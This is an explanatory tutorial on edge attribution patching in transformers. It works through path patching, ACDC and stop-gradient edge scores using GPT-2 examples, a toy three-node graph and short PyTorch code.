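# Edge attribution patching with stop-gradients: measuring the effect of one connection between two model components

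## Components, connections and the effect of replacing one of them

Edge attribution patching estimates how much a neural network's output depends on the signal that one component sends directly to another. It is a method from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations a trained model carries out internally. Researchers apply it mostly to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced it as a less computationally intensive substitute for an experiment in which researchers replace the signal on a single connection, run the model again and record how the output changes. The substitute uses gradients, and later versions add a stop-gradient to exclude indirect routes from the estimate. The experiment uses no gradients, but both require the same decisions about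 what counts as a component, what counts as a connection and what to put in place of the signal.

### A transformer as a graph

A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token position by a vector. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research runs its tests, passes these vectors through 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. A head or an MLP does not overwrite the vector it receives; it adds its own output to it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write one layer as two additions:

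$$r_{\text{mid}}^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + \sum_k \text{Attn}^{(i,k)}, \qquad r^{(i)} = r_{\text{mid}}^{(i)} + \text{MLP}^{(i)}$$

Here $r^{(i)}$ is the vector at one token position after layer $i$, and $k$ indexes the heads in that layer. The running sum $r$ is the residual stream.

The sum has one term for the original token embedding and one for the output of each earlier head and MLP. A head in the tenth layer therefore receives the output of a second-layer MLP as directly as that of a ninth-layer one. For this reason, many studies, including *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), draw connections between components in non-adjacent layers. The model's code stores only the total, so these connections come from rewriting the computation in an exactly equivalent form.

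The result is a directed graph without cycles. A node is a component whose output the researcher treats as one unit, here a head or an MLP. An edge is a direct connection from one node's output to a later node's input, and a path is a chain of edges. Every node has an edge to every later node that reads the residual stream, and one to the final step. That step turns the stream into logits, the raw scores for each candidate next token.

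The number of edges depends on how they are counted. If the nodes are the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, plus the token embedding as input and the logits as output, the graph has 11,611 edges. But each head reads the stream three times, to compute queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and the values determine what it copies from them. Counting a separate edge into each of the three gives 32,491 edges, in line with the 32,000 that Conmy and colleagues report. Some studies also treat the same head at different token positions as different nodes, which multiplies the count roughly by the length of the prompt.

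### A prompt pair, a metric and a replaced activation

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. This prompt is the clean input. For the corrupted input, they kept the rest of the wording but replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, David gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice, so nothing in the sentence singles out one person as the recipient.

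The metric is the number whose change the researcher wants to explain. Here it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 sentences of this kind, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tests GPT-2 small on the same task and reports 79.7% accuracy. That figure is presumably lower because it reflects a stricter count, since the logit difference compares only "Mary" with "John" and ignores any other word the model might have ranked higher.

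Activation patching then works as follows. Run the model on both inputs and store every node's output. Run it on the clean input again, but when the computation reaches the chosen node, discard its output and insert the one stored from the corrupted run. Let everything after that node recompute, and read off the metric. In the notation of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, with $\mathcal{M}$ for the model, $\mathcal{L}$ for the metric and "do" for a forced replacement, the effect of patching node $n$ is

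$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{corr}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{clean}})\big).$$

A large negative value means that the node's clean output was increasing the logit difference. Researchers average the effect over many prompt pairs, and some run the experiment in reverse, patching clean values into a corrupted run.

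The corrupted input determines what the measurement can detect. A head that only detects that the sentence is about giving something to someone has much the same output on the clean and corrupted prompts, so patching it will change little, however much the model relies on it. A node's output can also be replaced with zeros, its average output, or its output on a randomly drawn prompt. Li and Janson point out that any replacement can do damage in two ways. It deletes information about the clean input, which is the intended effect, and it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To separate these effects, they searched for the constant value that harms the model least. For the median head or MLP on the names task, the loss under this constant was only 11% of the loss under zeros, but 89% of the loss under a matched prompt with different names. They interpret this to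 mean that most of the harm from zeros is spoofing, and that matched prompts largely avoid it. They add that a good matched prompt is hard or impossible to construct for many behaviours outside such toy tasks.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Patching a node changes what every later node receives from it, and those later nodes pass the change on. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, explain the consequences with a graph of three nodes:

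```
A ───────────► B
│              ▲
└─────► C ─────┘
```

The total effect of A on B is the change in B when A takes a new value and C responds to it. The direct effect is the change in B when only the signal along the edge from A to B takes the new value, while C still receives the old one. The indirect effect is the effect that reaches B through C.

An invented example shows how much the total, direct and indirect effects can differ. Suppose A is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, C outputs 2A, and B outputs 3A − C. On the clean input, B equals 1. Patching A everywhere also changes C to 0, so B becomes 0, a total effect of −1. Patching A only where it enters B leaves C at 2, so B becomes −2, a direct effect of −3. If the change reaches B only through C, B becomes 3, an indirect effect of +2. The total effect is only a third the size of the direct effect because the indirect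 effect through C partly cancels it.

In this example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. The sum is exact only when the network is linear, although Lieberum and colleagues describe the total effect as that sum in general. If B outputs zero whenever 3A − C is negative, the direct effect shrinks to −1, but the indirect effect remains +2 and the total remains −1. Transformers contain many nonlinear steps, so the separate effects are well defined but need not add up to the total.

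The gap between direct and total effects also appears in large models. Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They computed the direct effect of each head and MLP on the logits and found that 45 nodes accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect. They then patched each of the 45 to measure its total effect, which followed the direct effect "only somewhat". The two nodes with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the paper offers only tentative explanations. One head in layer 24 had a far larger total effect than its direct effect suggested. It carried information from the text of the correct answer to the final token, where later heads used it to choose the letter. A node-level measurement can show that this head matters, but not which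 later heads use its output.

### The exact edge effect

To answer that question, the experimenter has to change what one later node receives and leave everything else alone. This is easy because the residual stream is a sum. If $x$ is the sum that enters node B on the clean input, Lieberum and colleagues replace it with $x - A(\text{clean}) + A(\text{corrupted})$. This changes only A's term in the sum, and only in the input to B.

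Kramár and colleagues give the formal definition. Call the upstream node $n_1$ and the downstream node $n_2$. The intermediate nodes are those on some indirect path between the two. The calculation begins by setting $n_1$ to its corrupted value, holding every node in the layers between at its clean value, and computing what $n_2$ would then output:

$$\tilde n_2 = n_2\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n_1 \leftarrow n_1(x_{\text{corr}})),\ \text{do}(\text{nodes between} \leftarrow \text{clean values})\big)$$

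A fresh run on the clean input follows, in which $n_1$ has its ordinary clean value again and the only intervention is to set $n_2$ to $\tilde n_2$. All nodes after $n_2$ recompute. The exact edge effect is the resulting change in the metric:

$$I(n_1 \to n_2) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n_2 \leftarrow \tilde n_2))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

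Under this definition, a change in $n_1$ reaches $n_2$ only through the edge between them, but the resulting change in $n_2$'s output can spread to the logits through all the later heads and MLPs. An edge can therefore have an effect near zero for two reasons. The output of $n_2$ may not depend on the input from $n_1$, or it may change a lot but have little effect on the logits, because the rest of the model does not use the change or because its effects along different routes cancel. For edges that end at the logits, there are no later components to recompute, so the exact edge effect is the direct effect on the output.

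Patching a node is the same as patching all its outgoing edges at once, as Li and Janson note. But the effects of patching those edges one at a time need not sum to the effect of patching the node, for the same reason that the direct and indirect effects in the three-node example need not sum to the total effect.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues measured something close to this in 2022 with a method they called path patching. Their procedure uses one attention head $h$ as the sender and chooses one or more receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream.

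1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted input and store all activations.
2. Start another run on the clean input. Set $h$ to its corrupted value and freeze every other attention head at its clean value.
3. In that same run, let the MLPs and the layer normalisations (which rescale the stream before each component reads it) recompute from whatever now reaches them.
4. Record the value each receiver would take under these conditions.
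5. Run the model on the clean input one last time with the receivers set to the recorded values and nothing frozen, and measure the logit difference.

Freezing the heads in step 2 removes every path from $h$ to a receiver that passes through another head, but step 3 preserves paths through MLPs. A path between heads that Wang and colleagues call direct may therefore run through several MLPs, whereas Kramár and colleagues hold those MLPs at their clean values. Allowing paths through MLPs suited Wang and colleagues' study, which set out to explain attention heads rather than MLPs, but the two procedures can give different values for the same pair of heads. Wang and colleagues also often patched several receivers together, which measured the joint effect of a group of connections.

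They worked backwards from the logits, first patching the direct path from each head to the output. Corrupting this path sharply lowered the logit difference for three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and head, counted from zero), which attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Corrupting it for two others, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference, so these heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer. The researchers then patched the paths from earlier heads to the queries of the three copying heads, and found four heads that steer attention away from "John". Repeating this step led to a circuit of 26 heads. A circuit is a subset of nodes and edges that researchers propose as the part of the model responsible for a behaviour.

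The same study shows that results can mislead when later nodes are allowed to change. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three copying heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before compensated for the loss. That total alone would suggest that the three heads hardly matter. Path patching to the logits prevents this compensation by freezing the other heads.

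Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of paths from input to output. Their device is to copy each node that feeds several others until every path has its own private copy of the input. A network of two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, each adding its output to the stream, then becomes

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0,$$

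with four copies of the input for four paths. To test the claim that $f_1$ makes no use of $f_0$, set $x_3$ to the corrupted input, leave the other three clean, and see whether the output moves. Patching a single edge is the special case in which all paths that cross that edge receive the corrupted input and all others the clean one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues identify the general quantity with the path-specific effect that Judea Pearl had defined in the theory of causal inference.

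They used it to test a standard account of induction heads, which continue a phrase that has appeared earlier in the text. In a two-layer model, the few paths in the account explained 28.2% of the effect of these heads on the model's loss. Adding paths in which other first-layer heads pass on information about the same token raised the figure to 48.6%. Claims about paths are precise enough for such a test to refute them, but a model has a great many paths. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP blocks in sequence, and a path can go through or around each one, which gives almost 17 million paths even without distinguishing between attention heads. There are far fewer edges, and each still identifies which component supplies input to which.

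### What exact measurement costs

Measuring the exact effect of each edge takes a separate run of the model. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and 200 prompt pairs, a number in the range Wang and colleagues used, this requires about 6.5 million runs. Syed and colleagues wanted exact values to compare with their estimates, but they patched every edge only on a task of completing Python documentation, for which they used a smaller model. They judged that doing the same on GPT-2 small would take too much computation. Dividing a model into finer nodes requires many more runs, because the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, which is too many to patch one by one, even without considering the edges between them.

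Conmy and colleagues automated the search for a circuit with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts with the full graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the signal on that edge with its corrupted value, and measures the increase in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and those of the intact model. This divergence is zero when two probability distributions agree. If the increase is below a threshold $\tau$, the edge is removed and carries its corrupted value in all later tests; otherwise it stays. ACDC thus tests most edges inside a model that is already partly corrupted, so its result for an edge can differ from the exact edge effect, and in one of the experiments the order of testing changed the result. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a range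 of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the names task it tended to miss the heads that make the right answer less likely, and recovered them only at very small thresholds. The published algorithm tests each edge once, so the number of runs grows quadratically with the number of nodes, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues write. Even so, one small model requires tens of thousands of runs in sequence, while a gradient estimate needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all edges together.

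## How a stop-gradient isolates one connection

### The first-order estimate

Backpropagation is the procedure that computes gradients when a network trains. If a researcher starts it from a metric such as the logit difference, one pass from the output back to the input gives the slope of the metric with respect to every number in every node's output. If the metric were a straight-line function of a node's output, slope times distance would equal the effect of patching that node. In a real model the product is only an estimate:

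$$\hat I(n) = \nabla_n \mathcal{L}\,\big|_{\text{clean}} \cdot \big(n(x_{\text{corr}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_n \mathcal{L}$ contains one slope for each number in the node's output. The dot product multiplies each slope by the change in the matching number and adds up the results. The sum is the node score, which is the first-order Taylor expansion of the activation-patching effect $I(n)$.

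Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of work that began at the AI company Anthropic, proposed the estimate as a fast approximation to activation patching. Kramár and colleagues point out that researchers had earlier used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network to prune. Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted run and estimates the effect of inserting clean activations. The formula above swaps the clean and corrupted runs to match the exact edge effect defined in the previous section.

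Syed and colleagues applied the approximation to every edge. For an edge from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $v$ (the $n_1$ and $n_2$ of the exact definition), the exact effect excludes routes from $u$ to $v$ that pass through intermediate nodes, so an estimate must exclude them too. Multiplying the derivative of $v$ with respect to $u$ by the derivative of the metric with respect to $v$ does not exclude them, because the first derivative, as backpropagation normally computes it, covers every route from $u$ to $v$.

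### An edge that ordinary backpropagation misses

Take three nodes that each output a single number, and a metric that adds them up:

$$m = -\frac{u^2}{2}, \qquad v = 2(u+m) + (u+m)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = u + m + v$$

Let node $u$ be 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Node $u$ feeds $v$ both directly and through $m$, so $m$ is an intermediate node for the edge $u \to v$. On the clean input, $m$ is −0.5 and $v$ is 1.25.

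The exact edge effect is the change in the metric when $v$ reads 0 instead of 1 and $m$ stays at −0.5. Then $v$ becomes $2(-0.5) + (-0.5)^2 = -0.75$, a fall of 2. The metric adds $v$, so it also falls by 2, and the exact edge effect is −2.

The chain rule gives the ordinary derivative at the clean values:

$$\frac{dv}{du} = \big(2 + 2(u+m)\big)\left(1 + \frac{dm}{du}\right) = 3 \times (1 - 1) = 0$$

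The direct route contributes a slope of 3 and the route through $m$ contributes a slope of −3, so the total derivative is zero. A score based on this derivative would also be zero, and a researcher who kept only the highest-scoring edges would discard an edge that moves the metric by 2.

### What a stop-gradient does

A stop-gradient leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass and treats it as a constant in the backward pass:

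$$\operatorname{sg}(x) = x \ \text{ (forward)}, \qquad \frac{\partial \operatorname{sg}(x)}{\partial x} = 0 \ \text{ (backward)}$$

No ordinary function of $x$ behaves like this. The stop-gradient is an instruction to the software that computes derivatives, and the two most common libraries both provide it: PyTorch as `detach`, JAX as `stop_gradient`. In PyTorch, the example looks like this:

```python
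u = torch.tensor(1.0, requires_grad=True)

m = -u**2 / 2
v = 2*(u + m) + (u + m)**2
torch.autograd.grad(v, u)      # 0: both routes

m = (-u**2 / 2).detach()       # JAX: jax.lax.stop_gradient(-u**2 / 2)
v = 2*(u + m) + (u + m)**2
torch.autograd.grad(v, u)      # 3: the direct route only
```

The value of $v$ is 1.25 both times, because `detach` changes nothing in the forward pass. Only the derivative differs.

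This derivative is the right one for an edge because of what the exact experiment holds fixed. Write $v = g(u, m)$, where $m$ itself depends on $u$. The total derivative has two terms:

$$\frac{dv}{du} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial u} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial m}\,\frac{dm}{du}$$

In the exact experiment, $m$ stays at its clean value while $u$ changes, so the change in $v$ is $g(u_{\text{corr}}, m_{\text{clean}}) - g(u_{\text{clean}}, m_{\text{clean}})$. The first-order approximation to this difference is $\partial g/\partial u$ times the change in $u$. A stop-gradient on $m$ sets $dm/du$ to zero, which leaves only that term. Stopping the gradient at an intermediate node is therefore the first-order counterpart of holding the node at its clean value. Kramár and colleagues use the same equivalence for a different purpose when they set the gradient through a whole layer to zero, which they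 note amounts to patching in the layer's clean outputs.

The equivalence depends on which run is used to compute the gradient. A stop-gradient holds an intermediate node at its value in that run. Nanda uses the corrupted run, so the intermediate nodes stay at their corrupted values. To hold them at another value, such as their average over many prompts, a researcher also has to insert that value in the forward pass.

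### The edge score as a product of three factors

A linear approximation can replace each of the two steps in the exact edge effect. For the first, which computes the output $\tilde v$ that $v$ would have with only the edge from $u$ patched,

$$\tilde v - v_{\text{clean}} \approx J_{u \to v}\,(u_{\text{corr}} - u_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $J_{u \to v}$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each number in $v$ with respect to each number in $u$, with a stop-gradient on every intermediate node. For the second,

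$$\mathcal{L}(v \leftarrow \tilde v) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} \approx \nabla_v \mathcal{L}\,\big|_{\text{clean}}\,(\tilde v - v_{\text{clean}}).$$

Substituting the first approximation into the second gives the edge score:

$$\hat I(u \to v) = \underbrace{\nabla_v \mathcal{L}\,\big|_{\text{clean}}}_{\text{metric's gradient at } v}\ \underbrace{J_{u \to v}}_{\text{direct Jacobian}}\ \underbrace{(u_{\text{corr}} - u_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{change in } u}$$

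In the example, the three factors are 1, 3 and −1, so the edge score is −3, while the exact edge effect is −2. The sign and rough size are right, and the error comes from the squared term in the formula for $v$. If $u$ moved only a fraction $t$ of the way from 1 to 0, the exact effect would be $-3t + t^2$ and the estimate would be $-3t$. At $t = 0.1$, the exact effect is −0.29 and the estimate is −0.30. The second step adds no error here because the metric is linear in $v$, but in a transformer both steps usually add error.

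Reversing the direction of patching changes the size of an edge score as well as its sign, so scores from studies that patch in opposite directions are not interchangeable. On the corrupted run, where $u$, $m$ and $v$ are all 0, the direct slope is 2, so the estimated effect of sending the clean $u$ along the edge is +2. The exact effect is +3. The stop-gradient makes no difference on this run because the slope of $m$ at $u = 0$ is zero. On the clean run, the estimate is either 0 or −3, depending on whether the stop-gradient is used.

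The change in $u$ comes from two complete runs of the model, so it includes every difference in $u$ between the prompts, whichever earlier nodes that difference came through. The stop-gradients do not affect this factor.

In a transformer, the direct Jacobian is simple because the residual stream carries $u$'s contribution forward to $v$ unchanged. Kramár and colleagues split this Jacobian into the Jacobian of what $u$ adds to the stream with respect to $u$, and the Jacobian of $v$ with respect to the stream it reads. Nanda describes the same idea by imagining a copy of the residual stream made just before $v$, so that $v$ reads the copy and everything else reads the original. The gradient of the metric with respect to the copy includes only what passes through $v$, and its dot product with the change in $u$'s contribution to the stream is the edge score. Taking the gradient at the copy has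 the same effect as the stop-gradients, because the calculation never differentiates through the layers between $u$ and $v$.

### Computing the score without building the Jacobian

If $u$ and $v$ each hold 768 numbers, the width of the residual stream in GPT-2 small, the Jacobian has 589,824 entries, and building it one row at a time takes 768 backward passes. The edge score doesn't need the matrix itself, only its product with the metric's gradient. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, describe the standard shortcut. Compute the gradient of the metric at $v$, treat it as a constant, multiply it by $v$ to get a single number, and differentiate that number with respect to $u$. This takes two backward passes whatever the size of $v$:

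```python
def edge_score(u_clean, u_corr, v_from_u, grad_v):
    # grad_v: gradient of the metric at v, from an ordinary
    #         backward pass on the clean input
    # v_from_u: recomputes v from u, with every intermediate
    #           node detached inside it
    u = u_clean.detach().requires_grad_()
    v = v_from_u(u)
    (grad_u,) = torch.autograd.grad(v, u, grad_outputs=grad_v)
    return (grad_u * (u_corr - u_clean)).sum()
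```

The backward pass inside the function starts at $v$. If it started at the metric, it would also include paths from $u$ that bypass $v$. In the example, $u$ feeds the metric directly with a slope of 1, so a backward pass from $\mathcal{L}$ with $m$ detached gives 4, and the score is −4 instead of −3.

Marks and colleagues removed indirect routes by subtraction. They computed the full derivative of $v$ with respect to $u$ and subtracted, for each intermediate node, the product of the Jacobian from $u$ to that node and the Jacobian from that node to $v$:

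$$\nabla_v \mathcal{L}\left(\frac{dv}{du} - \sum_m \frac{dv}{dm}\,\frac{dm}{du}\right)(u_{\text{corr}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

In the example, this gives $1 \times (0 - 3 \times (-1)) \times (-1) = -3$, the same as with a stop-gradient. The two methods can disagree when one intermediate node feeds another. Suppose a route runs from $u$ to $m_1$ to $m_2$ to $v$. If the Jacobians in the sum are ordinary derivatives covering all routes, this route appears in the terms for both $m_1$ and $m_2$, so the formula subtracts it twice.

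That problem didn't arise in Pythia-70M, the model Marks and colleagues studied. In Pythia models, the attention heads and MLP of a layer work in parallel on the same input, and the subtraction spans only one layer, so no intermediate feeds another. In GPT-2, the MLP's input includes the output of the attention heads in its own layer, so the subtraction would need further terms to correct the double count. Stop-gradients need no such correction because they block the gradient along the indirect routes.

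### The score of an edge is not the score of a path

The stop-gradients apply only between $u$ and $v$. The metric's gradient at $v$ is an ordinary gradient that covers every route from $v$ to the output. This matches the exact edge effect, where all nodes after $v$ recompute.

The example does not show this because $v$ reaches the metric by only one route. We can add a fourth node $w = 2v$ and let the metric be $u + m + v + w$. The gradient at $v$ is now 3 (1 from the direct route and 2 through $w$), so the score of the edge $u \to v$ becomes $3 \times 3 \times (-1) = -9$. This score is the sum of the contributions from two complete paths, −3 from $u \to v \to \mathcal{L}$ and −6 from $u \to v \to w \to \mathcal{L}$.

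A researcher who wants the score of one complete path has to exclude alternative routes at every step. For a path $n_0 \to n_1 \to \dots \to n_k \to \mathcal{L}$, let $J_i$ be the Jacobian of $n_i$ with respect to $n_{i-1}$ with a stop-gradient on every node between them. Such a Jacobian is local to one edge. Let $\nabla^{\text{dir}}_{n_k}\mathcal{L}$ be the gradient along the last edge alone, from $n_k$ to the metric. The path score is the product

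$$\hat I(n_0 \to n_1 \to \dots \to n_k \to \mathcal{L}) = \nabla^{\text{dir}}_{n_k}\mathcal{L}\ J_k\,J_{k-1} \cdots J_1\,\big(n_0(x_{\text{corr}}) - n_0(x_{\text{clean}})\big).$$

In the original three-node example, the path $u \to m \to v \to \mathcal{L}$ scores $1 \times 3 \times (-1) \times (-1) = 3$. This path cancelled the direct one in the ordinary derivative, and the stop-gradient on $m$ removed it from the score for the edge $u \to v$.

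Kramár and colleagues write the whole gradient at a node as a sum over such paths, each identified by the layers it passes through. An edge score is a similar but partial sum, which includes only the complete paths that begin with the edge $u \to v$. An edge into the MLP in the second of GPT-2 small's 12 layers has 20 attention and MLP blocks after it, so its score combines more than a million paths, even if all the heads in a layer count as one block. A high score therefore indicates that the signal from $u$ to $v$ matters to the output, but doesn't show where the signal goes after $v$. Finding that out requires looking at the edges that leave $v$.

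### "Direct" depends on the list of nodes

The researcher chooses which components count as nodes and places a stop-gradient on every intermediate node. The gradient still flows through any component not counted as a node, so any route through that component is treated as part of the edge.

If the researcher in the three-node example had not listed $m$ as a node and had treated its formula as part of the connection between $u$ and $v$, the edge $u \to v$ would use the full derivative and score 0. $m$ would now respond to the new $u$, so $v$ would fall from 1.25 to 0 and the exact edge effect would change to −1.25. The score of 0 is correct by definition for this list of nodes, but would be a bug if $m$ were listed. It is still a poor estimate of the effect, because the two routes cancel only for very small changes around $u = 1$.

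Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute during path patching, so a gradient version of their method would put stop-gradients only on the attention heads. The score for a pair of heads would then include indirect effects through MLPs, which Kramár and colleagues' estimate excludes.

The list also determines which edges exist. Kramár and colleagues treat a head's query, key and value inputs as separate nodes from its output. Each head's output connects to the queries, keys and values of later heads, and those connect to their own head's output. Two heads' outputs are therefore connected by several two-edge paths instead of a single edge, and each edge has its own score. Marks and colleagues place nodes on the residual stream at every layer. No edge in their graph skips a layer, so the influence of an early MLP on a late one always appears as a long path through the stream.

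Splitting a component into smaller nodes doesn't always change an edge's score. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' activations plus a constant. If each neuron is its own node, stop-gradients on all of them block the same routes as one stop-gradient on the MLP's output, so an edge that bypasses that layer gets the same score either way.

Most of these graphs don't include layer normalisation as a node. It rescales the stream by a factor that depends on $u$, so a small part of $u$'s effect on $v$ passes through that factor, and an ordinary edge score includes it. Nanda suggests treating the factor as a constant, which requires one more stop-gradient and removes this part of the effect from the score.

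### Where the code goes wrong

In practice, most of the work is finding every intermediate node. For an edge from an attention head in layer 3 to the MLP in layer 5 of a model built like GPT-2, the intermediates are the MLP in layer 3, all the heads and the MLP in layer 4, and the heads in layer 5, which write to the residual stream before the layer-5 MLP reads it. The other heads in layer 3 don't count because they don't receive the upstream head's output. In a model with parallel layers, like Pythia, the only intermediates are the heads and the MLP in layer 4. Code written for one design can give wrong results on the other without any warning.

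If an intermediate node is not detached, the score includes the routes through it. As the example shows, that can turn −3 into 0, and in other cases it can make a weak edge look strong. If a node stands for a head's output at all token positions, the stop-gradients must also cover all positions, which is easy to overlook. Detaching only the activations at the last token still counts the routes through MLPs at earlier tokens. Detaching extra nodes that do not lie between $u$ and $v$ is harmless, because a stop-gradient on a node that $u$ can't influence, or that can't influence $v$, doesn't change the derivative. It is therefore safer to detach every head and MLP in the layers between than to work out a minimal list.

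If a loop over the layers from $u$ to $v$ also detaches $v$ itself, it cuts the connection it was meant to measure, and every edge scores zero. PyTorch normally raises an error when code tries to compute the derivative of a detached value, but JAX returns zeros without an error.

Stopping the residual stream is the subtlest of these errors, because the two versions of the code differ only in a pair of brackets:

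```python
r = r + mlp(r).detach()        # right: only the MLP's output is constant
r = (r + mlp(r)).detach()      # wrong: the whole stream is constant
```

Both lines produce the same stream in the forward pass. In the first, the gradient still flows through `r`, which carries $u$'s contribution to $v$. The second blocks both the route through the MLP and the direct route, so the edge score is zero again. The stop-gradient belongs on what a component adds to the stream, before the addition.

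A small numerical test catches most of these faults. The test moves $u$ a hundredth of the way towards its corrupted value, inserts the stored clean outputs of all intermediate nodes, and measures the change in $v$. This change should be very close to a hundredth of what the direct Jacobian predicts for the full move. In the three-node example, $v$ changes by −0.0299, and the Jacobian predicts −0.03 for the small step. If the test and the gradient code take their intermediate nodes from the same incomplete list, their results will match but both will be wrong, so the list needs a separate check against the model's architecture.

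## How edge scores differ from node scores

A node's score equals the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges, but the exact effects of patching those edges need not add up to the exact effect of patching the node. A node can also have a small score when its edges have large ones, because edge scores with opposite signs cancel.

### The node score as a sum over paths

The node score of $u$ multiplies the change in $u$ by the metric's gradient at $u$. That gradient covers every route from $u$ to the metric. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, write it out with a formula they credit to a 1974 paper by Bauer. Multiply the derivatives along each path, then add up the products:

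$$\nabla_u \mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{paths } p \text{ from } u \text{ to } \mathcal{L}}\ \ \prod_{(a \to b) \in p} J_{a \to b}$$

Identifying each path by the set $s$ of layers it passes through, as Kramár and colleagues do, splits the node score into one term per set:

$$\hat I(u) = \sum_{s \in S} \hat I_s(u)$$

Here $S$ contains every subset of the layers after $u$, and the empty subset is the direct path to the logits.

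The three-node example from the previous section has four paths from $u$ to the metric. Their scores are −1 for $u \to \mathcal{L}$, −3 for $u \to v \to \mathcal{L}$, +1 for $u \to m \to \mathcal{L}$ and +3 for $u \to m \to v \to \mathcal{L}$. They add up to a node score of 0.

Backpropagation is fast because it computes this total without listing the paths. But as Du and colleagues point out, the total alone isn't enough to tell whether a few paths dominate. They recover some of that information by taking the maximum wherever ordinary backpropagation adds. This finds the path with the highest product of derivatives, in time that still grows linearly with the size of the graph. An earlier method had to enumerate the paths, 40,000 of them in a two-layer network. Edge scores instead divide the total by grouping paths according to their first step.

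### Why outgoing edge scores add up

Every path from $u$ to the metric begins with exactly one edge. Let $\text{out}(u)$ be the set of nodes that receive $u$ directly, with the metric itself counted as one of them. Grouping the paths by their first edge and factoring that edge out gives

$$\nabla_u \mathcal{L} = \sum_{v \in \text{out}(u)} \Bigg(\sum_{\text{paths } p \text{ from } v \text{ to } \mathcal{L}}\ \prod_{(a \to b) \in p} J_{a \to b}\Bigg) J_{u \to v} = \sum_{v \in \text{out}(u)} \nabla_v \mathcal{L}\ J_{u \to v}.$$

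The bracket is the gradient at $v$, by the same path formula, and it equals 1 when $v$ is the metric. Multiplying both sides by the change in $u$ turns the left side into the node score and each term on the right into an edge score:

$$\hat I(u) = \sum_{v \in \text{out}(u)} \hat I(u \to v)$$

The proof requires the edges to cover every direct route exactly once. If a graph leaves out the edges to the logits, the sum of the edge scores omits $u$'s direct effect. If the code fails to detach an intermediate node, the sum counts some paths twice. In the example, omitting the stop-gradient on $m$ makes the three edge scores add up to +3 instead of 0. Comparing the sum with the node score is a quick test of edge-scoring code. It detects a node that the code treats as a recipient but fails to detach, but not a node that is missing from the graph altogether.

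The result applies to signed scores on a single prompt pair. Syed and colleagues rank edges by absolute value, and the absolute scores of a node's outgoing edges add up to at least the absolute node score, often much more. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes scoring a component by summing the absolute scores of all edges that enter or leave it. By that rule, $u$ scores 8 in the example, while its node score is 0. Absolute values cannot cancel, but their sum no longer estimates the effect of patching the node.

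The scores of different nodes cannot always be added together either. Nanda notes that an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, but that adding the scores of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 does not work. In the path formula, the layer-7 head's score already includes the paths that run through the layer-8 head, so the sum counts those paths twice. The scores of edges on the same path overlap in the same way.

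### Exact effects need not add up

The table lists every node and edge in the example. Each exact effect comes from replacing the value and recomputing the metric, which is 1.75 on the clean input.

| Node or edge | Score | Exact effect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Node $u$ | 0 | −1.75 |
| $u \to \mathcal{L}$ | −1 | −1 |
| $u \to v$ | −3 | −2 |
| $u \to m$ | +4 | +2.25 |
| Node $m$ | +2 | +2.25 |
| $m \to \mathcal{L}$ | +0.5 | +0.5 |
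| $m \to v$ | +1.5 | +1.75 |
| Node $v$ | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| $v \to \mathcal{L}$ | −1.25 | −1.25 |

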